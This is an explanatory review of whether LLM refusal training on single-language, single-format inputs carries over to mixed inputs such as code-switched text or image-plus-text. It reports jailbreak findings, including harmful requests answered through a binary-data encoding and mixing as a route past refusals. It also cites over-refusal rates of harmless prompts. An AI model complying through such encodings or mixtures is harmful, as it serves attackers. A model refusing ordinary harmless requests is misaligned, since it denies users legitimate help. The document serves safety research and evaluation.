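# Does Safety Training on Single Input Types Carry Over to Mixed Inputs?

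## Pure inputs, mixed inputs and how failure is measured

In safety training, developers teach a large language model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. This follows pretraining, in which the model picks up languages, programming, file formats and much else by learning to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Most published examples for safety training are pure inputs, which contain only one kind of content, usually English prose. Users also send mixed inputs, which combine two or more kinds, such as a sentence in two languages, a paragraph with program code inside it, or a photograph with a question. Researchers have to test whether refusals learned on pure inputs carry over to mixed ones, and the answer depends a good deal on how they measure failure.

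### How safety training works

Developers use three main methods, often one after another. In supervised fine-tuning they collect requests, attach a suitable reply to each (a refusal where the request is harmful, a helpful answer where it is not) and adjust the model's parameters so that the attached reply becomes more probable. Preference optimization needs two replies per request and a judgement, from a person or another model, about which is better. Its best-known form, direct preference optimization, pushes up the quantity

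log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)]

where x is the request, y⁺ and y⁻ are the better and the worse reply, π is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, and π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. Comparing with the frozen copy discourages the model from drifting far from where it began. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own replies, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the highly graded ones more likely. The scorer is often a second model fitted to human preferences or to an AI's judgements.

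All three methods adjust the model using a finite list of requests, so its behaviour on kinds of request missing from the list depends on how far the training generalizes. *MPO* (2025), a paper on multilingual safety training, gives one measure of how this generalization weakens. It translated 100 English preference examples and checked, across six languages, how strongly three open models favoured the safe reply over the unsafe one. The margin was significantly smaller in languages with little available text.

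Published safety datasets are mostly in English. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open text datasets for evaluating or improving safety, all published by December 2024. Of these, 113 (78.5%) were only in English, ten were only in Chinese, and 16 covered English along with other languages. Chat-style questions and instructions made up the largest group. Few datasets came from real conversations, and only six held examples of good exchanges made specifically for training. The review leaves out companies' private data. It also excludes image, audio and code-generation datasets, so its figures are relevant to language but not to the other kinds of mixing.

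Cost only partly explains the imbalance. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, point out that native speakers are slow and costly to recruit for such sensitive work, that human red-teaming (people trying to provoke harmful answers) rarely covers smaller languages at scale, and that machine translation misses local context. Language models that could write or translate the material also often refuse to, because the content is harmful by design. According to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, most alignment methods were designed for English and rely on large annotated datasets that most languages lack. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found only a few papers that had run multilingual training experiments at all.

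### Mismatched generalization

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model is trained on and those it receives later. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, write it as P(X, Y | training) ≠ P(X, Y | use), where X is the input and Y the correct output. Their example is an image classifier that learns to recognize chairs and bikes from photographs and then has to find them in paintings. Only the inputs change, since a painted chair should still be labeled a chair. Refusal has the same structure. When a harmful request arrives half in English and half in Korean, P(X) has changed, but P(Y | X), the right response to a given request, has not.

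In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) applied the idea to safety training and named the resulting failure mismatched generalization. They reasoned that pretraining covers more text, and more varied text, than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities on kinds of input that the safety data does not cover. Instruction-following carries over to those inputs. If refusal does not, the model complies with harmful requests as though they were harmless. In their clearest example, GPT-4 could read and answer harmful requests written in a text encoding normally used for binary data.

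It was plausible that safety training had skipped the encoding, but Wei and colleagues could not confirm this because they could not inspect the companies' training data. They also described a second failure, competing objectives, in which the wording of a prompt makes a model's training to be helpful conflict with its training to refuse. Attacks based on the two failures succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts they evaluated on the leading models of early 2023, but that figure does not show how much each failure contributed.

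They expected the mismatch to persist, and perhaps widen, in larger models, since new capabilities open up new kinds of input. Scale could also narrow it, because a model that recognizes the same meaning in two forms might refuse in both after safety training on only one. Current models differ. Neuwinger and colleagues measured the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils (most papers call it the attack success rate), on a standard set of 200 requests and on translations of them. Qwen3.5-27B complied with 0.5% of the English originals and an average of 0.4% of the translations. For Olmo-3.1-32B the rates were 0.0% and 13.7%. These inputs are all pure, so safety can transfer almost completely or quite badly even without mixing.

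### Two senses of "mixture"

In this literature, "mixture" can describe a training dataset or a single input. A mixed dataset might include English prompts, Korean prompts and images, with only one kind of content in each prompt. A mixed input combines kinds, as in a sentence with both English and Korean words. A model may have been trained on thousands of prompts in each language but never on such a sentence. Mixed datasets are the easier case, and learning theorists have proved guarantees for them. The subject here is mixed inputs, which require compositional generalization, meaning correct behaviour on new combinations of elements that each appeared in training.

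Mixed inputs divide further by where their meaning lies. In a form mixture, the meaning would be clear in any one kind of input, and mixing changes only how it looks. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example built from a real chatbot query: an English question about why one should do warm-up sets before the main exercise, with the words for "warm-up sets" and "exercise" in Korean. Rewriting it entirely in either language would lose nothing. A harmful form mixture should therefore be easy for a model that has learned what it should refuse. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues) treats the failure of safety to carry over between inputs with the same meaning as a key mechanism behind jailbreaks, the prompts that get around safety training.

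A joint-meaning mixture is an input whose meaning is clear only when its parts are read together. A harmless example is a photograph of a shop shelf with the question "How many are left?" The photograph doesn't contain the question, and the question doesn't specify what to count. Such a mixture can be harmful even if the text and image are each harmless alone, so a model that checks them separately could pass both and miss the harm.

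An image with text can count as either a pure or a mixed input. Ye, Counts and colleagues (2026) note in *From Images to Tasks* that some tasks, such as debugging code or translating a short passage, work equally well as text or as a screenshot, while others depend on combining visual and textual cues.

### The composition gap

Suppose testers write the same 100 harmful requests in three ways: wholly in English, wholly in a second language, and with the two languages mixed. The numbers that follow are invented. The model fulfils 5% of the requests in English, 9% in the second language and 20% in the mixture. The composition gap is the harmful compliance rate on the mixed input minus the rate on the worst of its pure components:

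gap = 20 − max(5, 9) = 11 percentage points

The 20% rate on mixed requests is not enough to show that mixing caused the failures. If the model had also fulfilled 20% of the requests in the second language alone, the gap would be zero, and the failures would be due to that language. Subtracting only the English rate gives 15 points, but four of those come from the second language rather than the combination. English is not always the safer language. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B complied with 13.0% of the English originals and 5.3% of the translated variants, so a tester who always treated English as the weaker component, or always as the stronger one, would be wrong about some models. The gap can also be negative, for instance when a few English words in a foreign sentence trigger a refusal.

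Even when testers run all three versions, the gap has two limitations. With 100 requests, a simple calculation that treats the two samples as independent gives the 11-point gap a 95% margin of error of nearly 10 points, so the gap is barely distinguishable from zero. Using the same requests throughout usually narrows the margin, because some requests are easy to refuse in every form. The gap also compares overall rates, so it doesn't show how many failures on mixed input are new, meaning that the model refused the same request in both pure forms. In the example, the model complied with at most 14 different requests in pure form, so anywhere from six to all 20 of the failures on mixed input could be new. Finding the exact number would require results for each request.

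When the meaning of a mixed input depends on combining its parts, the fair baseline is the same meaning expressed in a single input type, such as a text that describes what the image shows and then asks the question. The separate parts can't serve as a baseline because each may be harmless alone, in which case a model is right to answer it.

### Refusal, compliance and misunderstanding

A model can refuse a harmful request, comply with it, or misunderstand it and produce something irrelevant. Wei and colleagues used similar categories to score their tests, with "unclear" for replies that were off topic or showed no understanding of the prompt. Many tests use only two categories and count any reply that doesn't comply as safe.

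Suppose the model fulfilled 20 of the same 100 mixed requests, refused 50 and misunderstood 30. A two-way score would rate it 80% safe, although it refused only half the requests. The protection that comes from misunderstanding could disappear as the model improves. If a later version understood those 30 requests, its compliance rate could be between 20% and 50%, and the composition gap, with the pure rates unchanged, between 11 and 41 points.

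A two-way score overstates a model's safety most in mixed and less common languages, where comprehension is weakest and safety is most in doubt. *The Language Barrier* (2024) reported that models gave less relevant replies in languages with little training text, and *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) argues that multilingual tests which score refusal as yes or no often confuse safety with basic grammatical failure. Even with the three-way score, a confident but useless reply counted as compliance, because Wei and colleagues did not grade on-topic answers for accuracy.

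Testers need harmless inputs alongside harmful ones because over-refusal, the declining of harmless requests, can distort the results. A model that refused every mixed input would have no composition gap, but it would be useless to anyone who writes in two languages. Neuwinger and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B complied with only 0.4% of translated harmful requests but also refused 31.8% of harmless prompts built on the same sentence patterns. Some of those refusals may be defensible, since human raters accepted only 65% of the supposedly harmless prompts as harmless.

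### How common mixed inputs are

Mixed inputs matter more because attackers aren't the only people who send them. Images with text, at least, are routine. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia makes up 7.8% of ChatGPT messages, and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia, though the category includes requests to generate pictures as well as questions about them. Ye and colleagues analysed 42,617 Microsoft Copilot conversations in which users had uploaded an image, and found mundane tasks such as translating a menu, extracting names from a scanned list and counting items in a product display.

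People also ask for different things when they attach an image. Ye and colleagues fitted a detector to summaries of text-only tasks, and it flagged 76% of the image tasks as unfamiliar. A detector fitted to summaries of the image tasks flagged 43% of the text tasks. With a second method, the first figure was between 8% and 30%, so the exact share is unreliable, but the same asymmetry appeared with both methods. Safety training on text alone may therefore miss some of the subjects people raise with images, as well as the images themselves.

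Many people could mix languages when they use chatbots, but the measured rate is modest. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people who mainly use a language other than English now make up over half of active users. *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026) notes that code-switching, the alternation between languages within a conversation or sentence, is the norm for millions of people on social media and messaging platforms. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) puts bilinguals at 43% of the world's population and trilinguals at another 13%, but those shares come from weak secondary sources.

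People may well write differently to a machine than to each other. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) observed 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba, where people use four languages in daily life, as they held two short conversations with a chatbot. Only 13 messages contained more than one language, or 1.6% to 3.2% depending on the group and topic. Switching languages between messages was much more common, with 28% to 67% of participants doing it at least once in a given conversation. A chatbot normally processes earlier messages together with the latest one, so the model still receives these conversations as text in several languages. The chatbot always opened in English, which probably reduced the mixing.

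Software is another, less visible source of mixed inputs. For *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) collected 57,640 prompts that programmers had built into public code, and 6.3% of them contained more than one language, nearly always including English. That count covers only the text the programmers wrote. Many of these prompts have slots that are filled later, and an English instruction becomes a mixed input when, for example, a customer's Spanish email is inserted.

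## What learning theory does and does not guarantee

Learning theory gives a guarantee for datasets in which each input is of a single type, whatever the proportions of the types. It gives a guarantee for inputs that combine types only if the model and the training data have a particular structure.

### Datasets that mix pure inputs

Suppose a model's error rate is R₁ on English requests, R₂ on Korean requests, and so on up to R_k for the last kind. A dataset draws a share w₁ of its requests from the first kind, w₂ from the second and so on, and the shares add up to 1. The error rate on the whole dataset is

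R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_kR_k ≤ max(R₁, …, R_k)

because a weighted average can't exceed its largest member. If a model fulfils 5% of harmful English requests and 9% of harmful Korean ones, it fulfils 6.2% of a set that is 70% English and 30% Korean, and no other proportions can push the rate above 9%. This holds for any model, however its developers trained it. The one condition is that the requests of each kind stay the same while their proportions change, a form of distribution shift that Liu and colleagues call group selection bias.

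The bound starts from a single model whose error rates are already known. Work on multiple-source adaptation shows how to build such a model out of several specialists, each accurate on its own source of data. Averaging their outputs with fixed weights can fail badly. In some cases every such average is wrong half the time, although no specialist ever errs on its own source. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, instead let the weights vary with the input:

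h(x) = Σ zᵢQᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) / Σ zᵢQᵢ(x)

Here hᵢ is the i-th specialist, Qᵢ(x) is the probability of input x in that specialist's source, and zᵢ is a constant. A specialist therefore gets more weight on inputs that are common in its own source. If each specialist has an average loss of at most ε on its own source, then some choice of constants, with a little smoothing, keeps the loss below ε + δ on every mixture of the sources, for any δ above zero. Nobody needs to know the mixture in advance. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang, 2018) extends the result to cross-entropy, the loss that developers normally use to train language models, and gives a way to find the constants.

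Worst-group training produces one model directly. It minimizes the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss, rather than the average loss over all the training data. By the bound above, this also limits the loss on every mixture of the groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested it on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. Ordinary training gave 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst group.

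Worst-group training raised the second figure to 76.9%, but it made almost no difference on two other datasets, one of faces and one of sentence pairs. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example, so the worst group's training loss was already near zero and could hardly be reduced further. When Sagawa and colleagues also stopped training early, worst-group accuracy reached 86.0% on the birds, 88.3% on the faces and 77.7% on the sentence pairs. Language models are also large enough to memorize a safety dataset, so the error rates in the bound must be measured on requests of each kind that the model was not trained on.

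### Inputs outside every training distribution

A sentence that is half English and half Korean has probability zero under the English distribution, the Korean distribution and every weighted average of the two. A model could therefore respond correctly to every single-language input but comply with every harmful request that mixes the two languages. Its error rate would be zero on English, on Korean and on any dataset that combines single-language requests from both, so no theorem that relies only on single-language error rates can rule this model out.

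Mansour and colleagues did extend their guarantee beyond mixtures of the sources, at a price. In its simplest form, the extended bound is

loss in use ≤ ρ(ε + δ)

where ρ is the largest ratio between an input's probability in use and its probability in the closest mixture of sources. If no input is more than ten times as common in use, the loss is at most ten times as large. A single input that occurs in use but in none of the sources makes ρ infinite, and the bound is then empty. On such an input the smoothed combination weights all the specialists equally, which is a plain average of the sort that can be wrong half the time.

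Real safety datasets probably contain a few mixed inputs by accident, but these help only if they are common enough. If mixed inputs make up a share p of the training distribution and the overall error rate is R, the error rate on mixed inputs can be as high as R/p. With R at 0.5% and p at 5%, the error rate on mixed inputs is at most 10%. With p at 0.1%, the model could fail on every mixed input without pushing the overall error rate above 0.5%.

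The original training set of bird photographs included some waterbirds on land, though they were rare. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) instead removed one of the four combinations of bird and background from the training data entirely, then tested on all four. Averaged over the choice of missing combination, the worst-group accuracy of worst-group training fell from 87.3% to 42.3%. On the faces, where the combinations were of hair colour and gender, it fell from 91.0% to 67.8%. Newer variants that discover weak groups automatically, which Liu and colleagues survey, can still search only the training data.

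A more recent framework, which treats alignment as a generalization problem, has the same limit. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes the behaviour that developers want as a large population of requirements, each with its own inputs, loss function and acceptable loss. Developers train a model on a sample of requirements and then check it on a fresh sample. The paper's simpler method needs about 3,500 fresh requirements, with ten examples of each, to estimate how much worse the model does on the population than on its training requirements. That estimate is accurate to within 0.1, with 95% confidence. If the population contains only requirements about pure inputs, passing the check is no evidence about how the model handles mixed inputs.

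### Small weaknesses that add up

Even without a guarantee, safety training may work on mixed inputs, and if it fails, the cause may be ordinary. Suppose a model has a refusal margin m for each harmful request and complies with probability 1/(1 + eᵐ). The margin is 3 in a familiar language and format. An unfamiliar language lowers it by 2, and so does an unfamiliar format.

| Harmful request | Margin | Harmful compliance rate |
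|---|---|---|
| Familiar language and format | 3 | 4.7% |
| Unfamiliar language only | 1 | 26.9% |
| Unfamiliar format only | 1 | 26.9% |
| Unfamiliar language and format | −1 | 73.1% |

The composition gap is 46 percentage points, even though the two weaknesses don't interact. The curve that turns margins into probabilities is steepest around zero, so losing the first 2 units of margin adds 22 points to the compliance rate and losing the next 2 adds 46.

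Testers can check whether the combination does extra damage by converting each rate p back into a margin, ln((1 − p)/p), and seeing whether the losses add up. In this example, simple addition predicts a margin of −1 on the mixed requests. A measured compliance rate of 90%, or a margin of about −2.2, would suggest a further problem with the combination. A rate of 50%, or a margin of zero, would mean that the two weaknesses partly overlap. The check works best when the requests are similarly difficult, because averaging over easy and hard ones can make additive losses look like an interaction.

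The same arithmetic makes very low failure rates on pure inputs hard to interpret. Two models with margins of 5 and 8 on familiar requests would look almost equally safe in a test of 200 such requests, because the first would comply about once and the second probably never. If a mixed input reduced each margin by 4, the first would comply 27% of the time and the second 2%. Training that widens the margin on pure inputs could therefore prevent many failures on form mixtures (those that change only the form of a request), even if test scores on pure inputs hardly change.

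### Harm that lies in the combination

Widening the margin doesn't help with a joint-meaning mixture, where the harm appears only when the parts are read together. Consider a model that gives every input a harm score s, equal to one number for the text plus another for the image, and refuses when the total is above zero. In training it sees a certain text with a neutral image, a certain image with neutral text, and neutral text with a neutral image. All three are harmless. Because the score is a sum, these three cases fix the score of the pair that the model has never seen:

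s(text, image) = s(text, neutral) + s(neutral, image) − s(neutral, neutral)

If training brings all three known scores to −3, the new pair also gets −3 − 3 + 3 = −3, and the model answers. A sum could in principle give the right result, +1, if the text with a neutral image and the image with neutral text each scored −1 and the fully neutral input scored −3. But the training examples are all harmless, so nothing in them favours these scores over three scores of −3. Training would favour them if it included labelled examples of the harmful pair.

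Labels aren't enough when the harm depends on how the parts match. Suppose text A is harmful only with image A, and text B only with image B. For any sum of a text score and an image score,

s(A, A) + s(B, B) = s(A, B) + s(B, A)

The left side should be positive, since both pairs are harmful, and the right side should be negative. No additive scorer can classify all four pairs correctly, even after training on all of them.

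Neural networks can represent interactions between their inputs, so one might expect them to escape this limit. They can escape it on the training examples. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, studied kernel models, in which the internal representation stays fixed and training only adjusts how the model reads it. Such models approximate the training of neural networks, including fine-tuning, under certain conditions. For an input with parts z₁ and z₂, the output on a training example has the form

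f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)

The last term can store a separate correction for every pair in the training set, so the model can fit any labels. Lippl and Stachenfeld proved that for a pair outside the training set, this term disappears, leaving only f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂). A kernel model could therefore refuse every harmful pair in its training data and still treat a new pair as the sum of its parts. The proof assumes that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share.

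Real representations do not fully fit that assumption, because they also reflect which parts resemble each other. *Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory that allows complex relations between concepts. In its example, a person who has never seen a peacock eating rice can picture it after seeing a chicken do so. Similarly, a model might refuse an unfamiliar harmful pair because it resembles one from training. This would require a relevant pair in the training data and internal concepts basic enough for the two pairs to share.

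### Conditions that guarantee composition

A model can extend correctly to combinations it has never seen if it composes their parts in the right way and the training data reveal enough about each part. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, proved a general version for data that arise in two steps. Separate functions φ₁, …, φ_K first process the K parts, and a composition function C then joins the results:

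f(z₁, …, z_K) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K))

Apart from some technical conditions on smoothness and a starting point, the proof needs four things:

- The model uses the same composition function C as the process that generated the data.
- Every value of every part occurs somewhere in training.
- Each part occurs in enough different settings to reveal all of its effects. A shape that always stands half hidden behind another never shows its covered side.
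- The model fits the training data exactly.

Wiedemer and colleagues tested the theorem on images of two simple shapes. In the training images, one shape varied freely while the other stayed at or near a fixed configuration, so most combinations were missing. An ordinary network drew the training combinations well but failed on the full range, with an R² of −0.50. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average.) A network with the correct composition function built in scored 0.95. The ordinary network had enough capacity, since it reached 0.93 when trained on random combinations from the full range. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and one model generalized despite violating the third.

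Mahajan and colleagues proved a guarantee for classifiers. They assume that each attribute of an input, such as the type of bird or the background, contributes its own additive term to the logarithm of the input's probability. Each combination then becomes a string of zeros and ones that records which values are present. A classifier built on this structure can extend to a new combination whose string is a weighted sum of strings seen in training, with weights that add up to 1. With two kinds of bird and two backgrounds, any three combinations determine the fourth:

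waterbird on land = waterbird on water + landbird on land − landbird on water

The combinations that the training data determine in this way form the discrete affine hull, and Mahajan and colleagues proved that no guarantee is possible outside it. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially, but the number of random combinations needed for the hull to include all of them grows only slightly faster than the number of attributes and values.

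Applied to refusal, the same sum would be harmful mixed = harmful pure + harmless mixed − harmless pure. If the assumption held, developers could get a model to refuse harmful mixed inputs without training it on any. However, ordinary training does not exploit this structure. With one combination of bird and background missing from training, it scored 43.0% on the worst group, while the method Mahajan and colleagues designed around the additive terms scored 78.7%.

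Ordinary training on those three kinds of example might even do harm. If every request the model learns to refuse uses a single input type, and every mixed request gets a helpful answer, the model could learn to comply whenever a request is mixed. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this sort of error shortcut bias. In one of their tasks, a context cue indicated which of two images mattered, but the cue alone predicted the right answer for two thirds of the training data. Several kinds of image network learned to rely on the cue and did worse than chance on the combinations held out of training.

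Lippl and Stachenfeld also found a milder failure, the memorization leak. When the correct answer is a simple sum of two parts, a kernel model may still store some of it in the term for specific pairs. That term contributes nothing on new pairs, so the output shrinks towards zero. In one example, where all the training pairs included the same item, the model's output on new pairs was only two thirds of the correct value. Wider coverage reduced the shrinkage in the mathematics and in image networks. A partly memorized refusal margin would be smaller on new combinations even if neither part were a weakness by itself.

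### Whether language models meet the conditions

Language models don't clearly satisfy any of these sets of conditions. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that in language the composition function is unknown and a model has to learn it. The requirement about varied settings is hard to check even for images. *CoInD* (2025), a paper on image generators, connects its method to Wiedemer and colleagues' theorem but offers no guarantee, because it is hard to show that the data meet this requirement. An exact fit is also unrealistic, since many models still comply with some harmful requests in plain English.

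The broad coverage of pretraining may still help. If a language model represents a mixed input almost the same way as its English version, the input is hardly new to the part of the model that controls refusal, and the theorems about unseen combinations matter less. This is the most plausible reason to expect safety training to carry over, but only measurements on actual models can confirm it.

Evidence from image models suggests that the necessary structure is usually incomplete. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) looked for representations in which a red square is the sum of a vector for red and a vector for square. They proved that a model with this structure can generalize perfectly from very few combinations. In networks they trained from scratch, the structure emerged when the data covered many combinations, but adding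 more images of the same combinations didn't help. Large pretrained image models did better than chance on unseen combinations but were far from perfect. For transformers, the type of network behind language models, *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) describes the conditions for generalization as still unclear and notes that compositional representations don't always produce compositional behaviour.

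The most direct evidence on transformers comes from *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026), in which Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues trained small transformers to apply sequences of simple operations, such as sorting letters or picking out vowels, and tested them on new sequences. Models that learned only from final answers did well when a new sequence had the same overall effect as one from training, but their accuracy was close to zero when every new sequence had a new overall effect. Fine-tuning experiments with two larger pretrained models, Gemma 3-1B and Llama 3-8B, supported this finding, though in the Llama tests the researchers could not control for every other difference between the sequences.

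By analogy, safety training should carry over more easily to form mixtures than to joint-meaning mixtures, but sorting letters is very different from recognizing harm.

In the same experiments, transformers did much better when they learned to write out intermediate results as well as final answers. They handled new sequences of the same length almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell when operations appeared in unfamiliar positions. A reasoning model might likewise work out what a mixed input means before deciding whether to answer, but training on the separate skills may not be enough to teach it to do so. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), models that had lost certain skills didn't recover on deeper problems after retraining on those skills alone, and needed examples that combined them.

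Safety training for reasoning models shows a similar weakness. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-training methods on a 7-billion-parameter model. With either method, the model gave no unsafe responses when the harmful request was explicit. When it had to infer the harmful aim from separate pieces of text, 18% of responses were unsafe with one method and 45% with the other. The methods also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless prompts from 1.6% to 41.2% and 36.4% respectively, so some of the safe responses in the second case may have been indiscriminate refusals.

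## Image-recognition experiments with known training data

Researchers seldom know everything a language model saw in training, so they can't be certain that a particular combination was new to it. They can be certain with small image classifiers, because they build the whole training set themselves. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (Mason, Sasaki and colleagues, 2023) used such classifiers to test whether a network that has learned to handle several image corruptions one at a time can also handle them together.

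### Training on single corruptions

The six corruptions were altered contrast, blur, random pixel noise, inverted colours, a 90-degree rotation and a swirl. Mason and colleagues trained networks on clean images and on versions with one corruption each, then tested them on 160 combinations: 30 pairs, 40 triples, and 30 combinations each of four, five and six corruptions. Order matters because adding noise to a blurred image gives a different picture from blurring a noisy one. Since six corruptions can be applied in 720 orders, they tested every ordered pair but only a sample of the longer sequences. They used handwritten characters (47 classes), small photographs of objects (10 classes) and faces (388 people), with a different network for each, and compared three training methods.

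Ordinary training pooled the clean and corrupted images and minimized the average error. Invariance training added a second goal, which was to represent an image in the same way whatever its corruption. For versions r and s of one image, the extra loss was

−log [exp(sim(z_r, z_s)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(z_r, z′)/τ)]

where z_r and z_s are the network's internal representations of the two versions, sim measures their similarity, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over the representations z′ of other images in the batch. The loss is small when two versions of one image resemble each other more than they resemble anything else.

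The third method used a separate module for each corruption. The experimenters first trained the network to classify clean images, then fixed its parameters. Each module was an extra layer that learned to turn the representation of a corrupted image back into that of the clean one. For a combination of corruptions, the experimenters applied the corresponding modules one after another.

On single corruptions, all three methods came close to the accuracy of a network trained and tested on clean images. Accuracy fell with each added corruption. Ordinary and invariance training did far better than chance on pairs and fairly well on triples, but rarely beat chance on five or six. Because accuracy on single corruptions was so high, nearly all the extra error on combinations is a composition gap.

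Lost information can't explain the whole accuracy gap. Inverting an image's colours and rotating it are both reversible, so an image with both changes still contains everything needed to recognise it. Yet neither ordinary nor invariance training reached clean-image accuracy on any pair of changes, including this one.

Invariance training improved results only slightly, mostly on the photographs of objects. To find out why, Mason and colleagues scored how consistently each neuron responded to its preferred class under single corruptions. In their worked example, a neuron's activation was 1.000 on clean images, 0.998 with altered contrast and 0.955 with blur, which gives an invariance score of 0.955 out of 1. But the activation dropped to 0.638 when both corruptions were applied together.

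Invariance across single corruptions generally did not correlate meaningfully with accuracy on combinations of corruptions, although the correlation was positive for ordinary training on the photographs of objects. Accuracy rose when neurons responded to a combination much as they did to one of its components, but measuring that similarity requires examples of the combination.

Modules gave the best average accuracy in almost every comparison, but someone had to tell the system which corruptions each test image contained, an advantage that would be hard to reproduce in practice. Results varied a good deal with the random seed, the arbitrary starting point of a training run, mainly because the procedure for placing the modules chose different layers of the network. The main results come from one of three seeds, selected as the most instructive, and with another seed the modules did substantially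 worse on faces. A variant that cleaned up the image itself, one corruption at a time, did relatively poorly on combinations of two or three corruptions but often beat every other method on longer ones.

### Training on combined perturbations

An alternative is to put combinations in the training data. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) did this with adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image that an attacker tunes to cause as many errors as possible. It used six: shifts in hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, a small rotation, and faint noise added pixel by pixel. In adversarial training, the network learns from the most damaging versions of each image that the attacker can find.

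The order of tuned perturbations matters for two reasons. First, changing brightness adds a constant to each pixel value, while changing contrast multiplies it. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.5 ends at 0.91 if it gains 0.2 before being multiplied by 1.3, and at 0.85 if the multiplication comes first. Second, each step is tuned to the result of the previous one, so noise loses some of its effect if a later step alters the image. A network trained against pixel noise misclassified 58.2% of the images it had previously got right when a contrast change came before the noise, and 48.8% when the contrast change came after.

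Hsiung and colleagues therefore let the attacker search for the most damaging order. The table shows robust accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Robust accuracy is the percentage of images that a network still classified correctly under attack. "All five" means every perturbation except pixel noise.

| Training | No attack | Hue | Hue and saturation | All five | All five and pixel noise |
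|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 50.9 | 45.8 | 21.1 | 0.0 |
| Against pixel noise alone | 62.4 | 38.1 | 33.9 | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| Against all six combined | 60.0 | 51.0 | 48.2 | 38.9 | 11.8 |

Hue was the most damaging of the five perturbations for all three networks, so the composition gap on all five is about 30 points for ordinary training, 29 for training against pixel noise and 12 for training against combinations. When pixel noise is included, the network with ordinary training has no gap, because the noise alone reduces its accuracy to zero. Training against only pixel noise left the network less accurate than ordinary training did on the other five perturbations, so robustness to one kind of change did not carry over to the rest.

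Most of the fall in accuracy looks like the separate effects of the five perturbations added together. To estimate their combined effect, one can convert each accuracy into a margin, as in the earlier calculation for refusals, and subtract the five individual losses from the margin on unperturbed images. This predicts accuracies of 25%, 15% and 41% on all five perturbations combined, in the order of the table's rows, compared with measured accuracies of 21%, 9% and 39%. Combining the perturbations therefore did some additional damage, but much less than the total drop. The estimate is rough because the images vary in difficulty.

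Training on combinations helped largely because it made each perturbation less harmful. A hue shift lowered accuracy by 25 points in the ordinary network and by 9 points in the network trained on combinations. However, the experiment can't show how well training on all six perturbations separately would have worked, because no network in the comparison was trained that way.

Another test, on the small photographs of objects, separates the effect of training on combinations from the effect of tuning them. A network trained against pixel noise alone scored 8.1% on the five other perturbations in their most damaging order. Further adversarial training on images with random combinations of them raised this to 47.5%, and training on tuned combinations raised it to 67.8%. Random combinations thus produced about two thirds of the improvement. The best of these networks lost some protection against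 pixel noise alone, scoring 43.6% compared with 55.8% for the network trained only against noise.

Developers may not need to collect real examples of every combination. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method that learns one model of how contrast varies and another of how brightness varies, each from images that differ in only that respect. Applying one model to the output of the other produces images with both changes, so the classifier still trains on combinations. Classifiers trained this way were nearly 25% more robust than the baselines to images with high brightness and high contrast.

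### Whether scale or diversity closes the gap

The networks in these experiments were small by current standards, so larger models or more data might remove the problem, though there is little sign of this for single corruptions. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) compared popular image models and found that robustness did not necessarily increase with model or training set size. Later experiments on combinations mostly used different tasks, such as recognizing a familiar shape in an unfamiliar colour, so they test the same idea but do not directly replicate Mason and colleagues' result.

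Uselis and colleagues most clearly separated the effect of more training data from the effect of more diverse data. Their networks had to identify two properties of an image, such as a digit and its colour, after training on only some of the possible pairs. With four times as many images of the same pairs, accuracy was still 60–80% lower on unseen pairs than on familiar ones. Accuracy on unseen pairs improved when training covered more of the possible pairs. It was at chance with less than a tenth of the pairs in training, 60–80% with between a quarter and three quarters, and above 90% on most datasets with more than three quarters. These figures are optimistic because the experimenters used the test images to choose the best version of each network.

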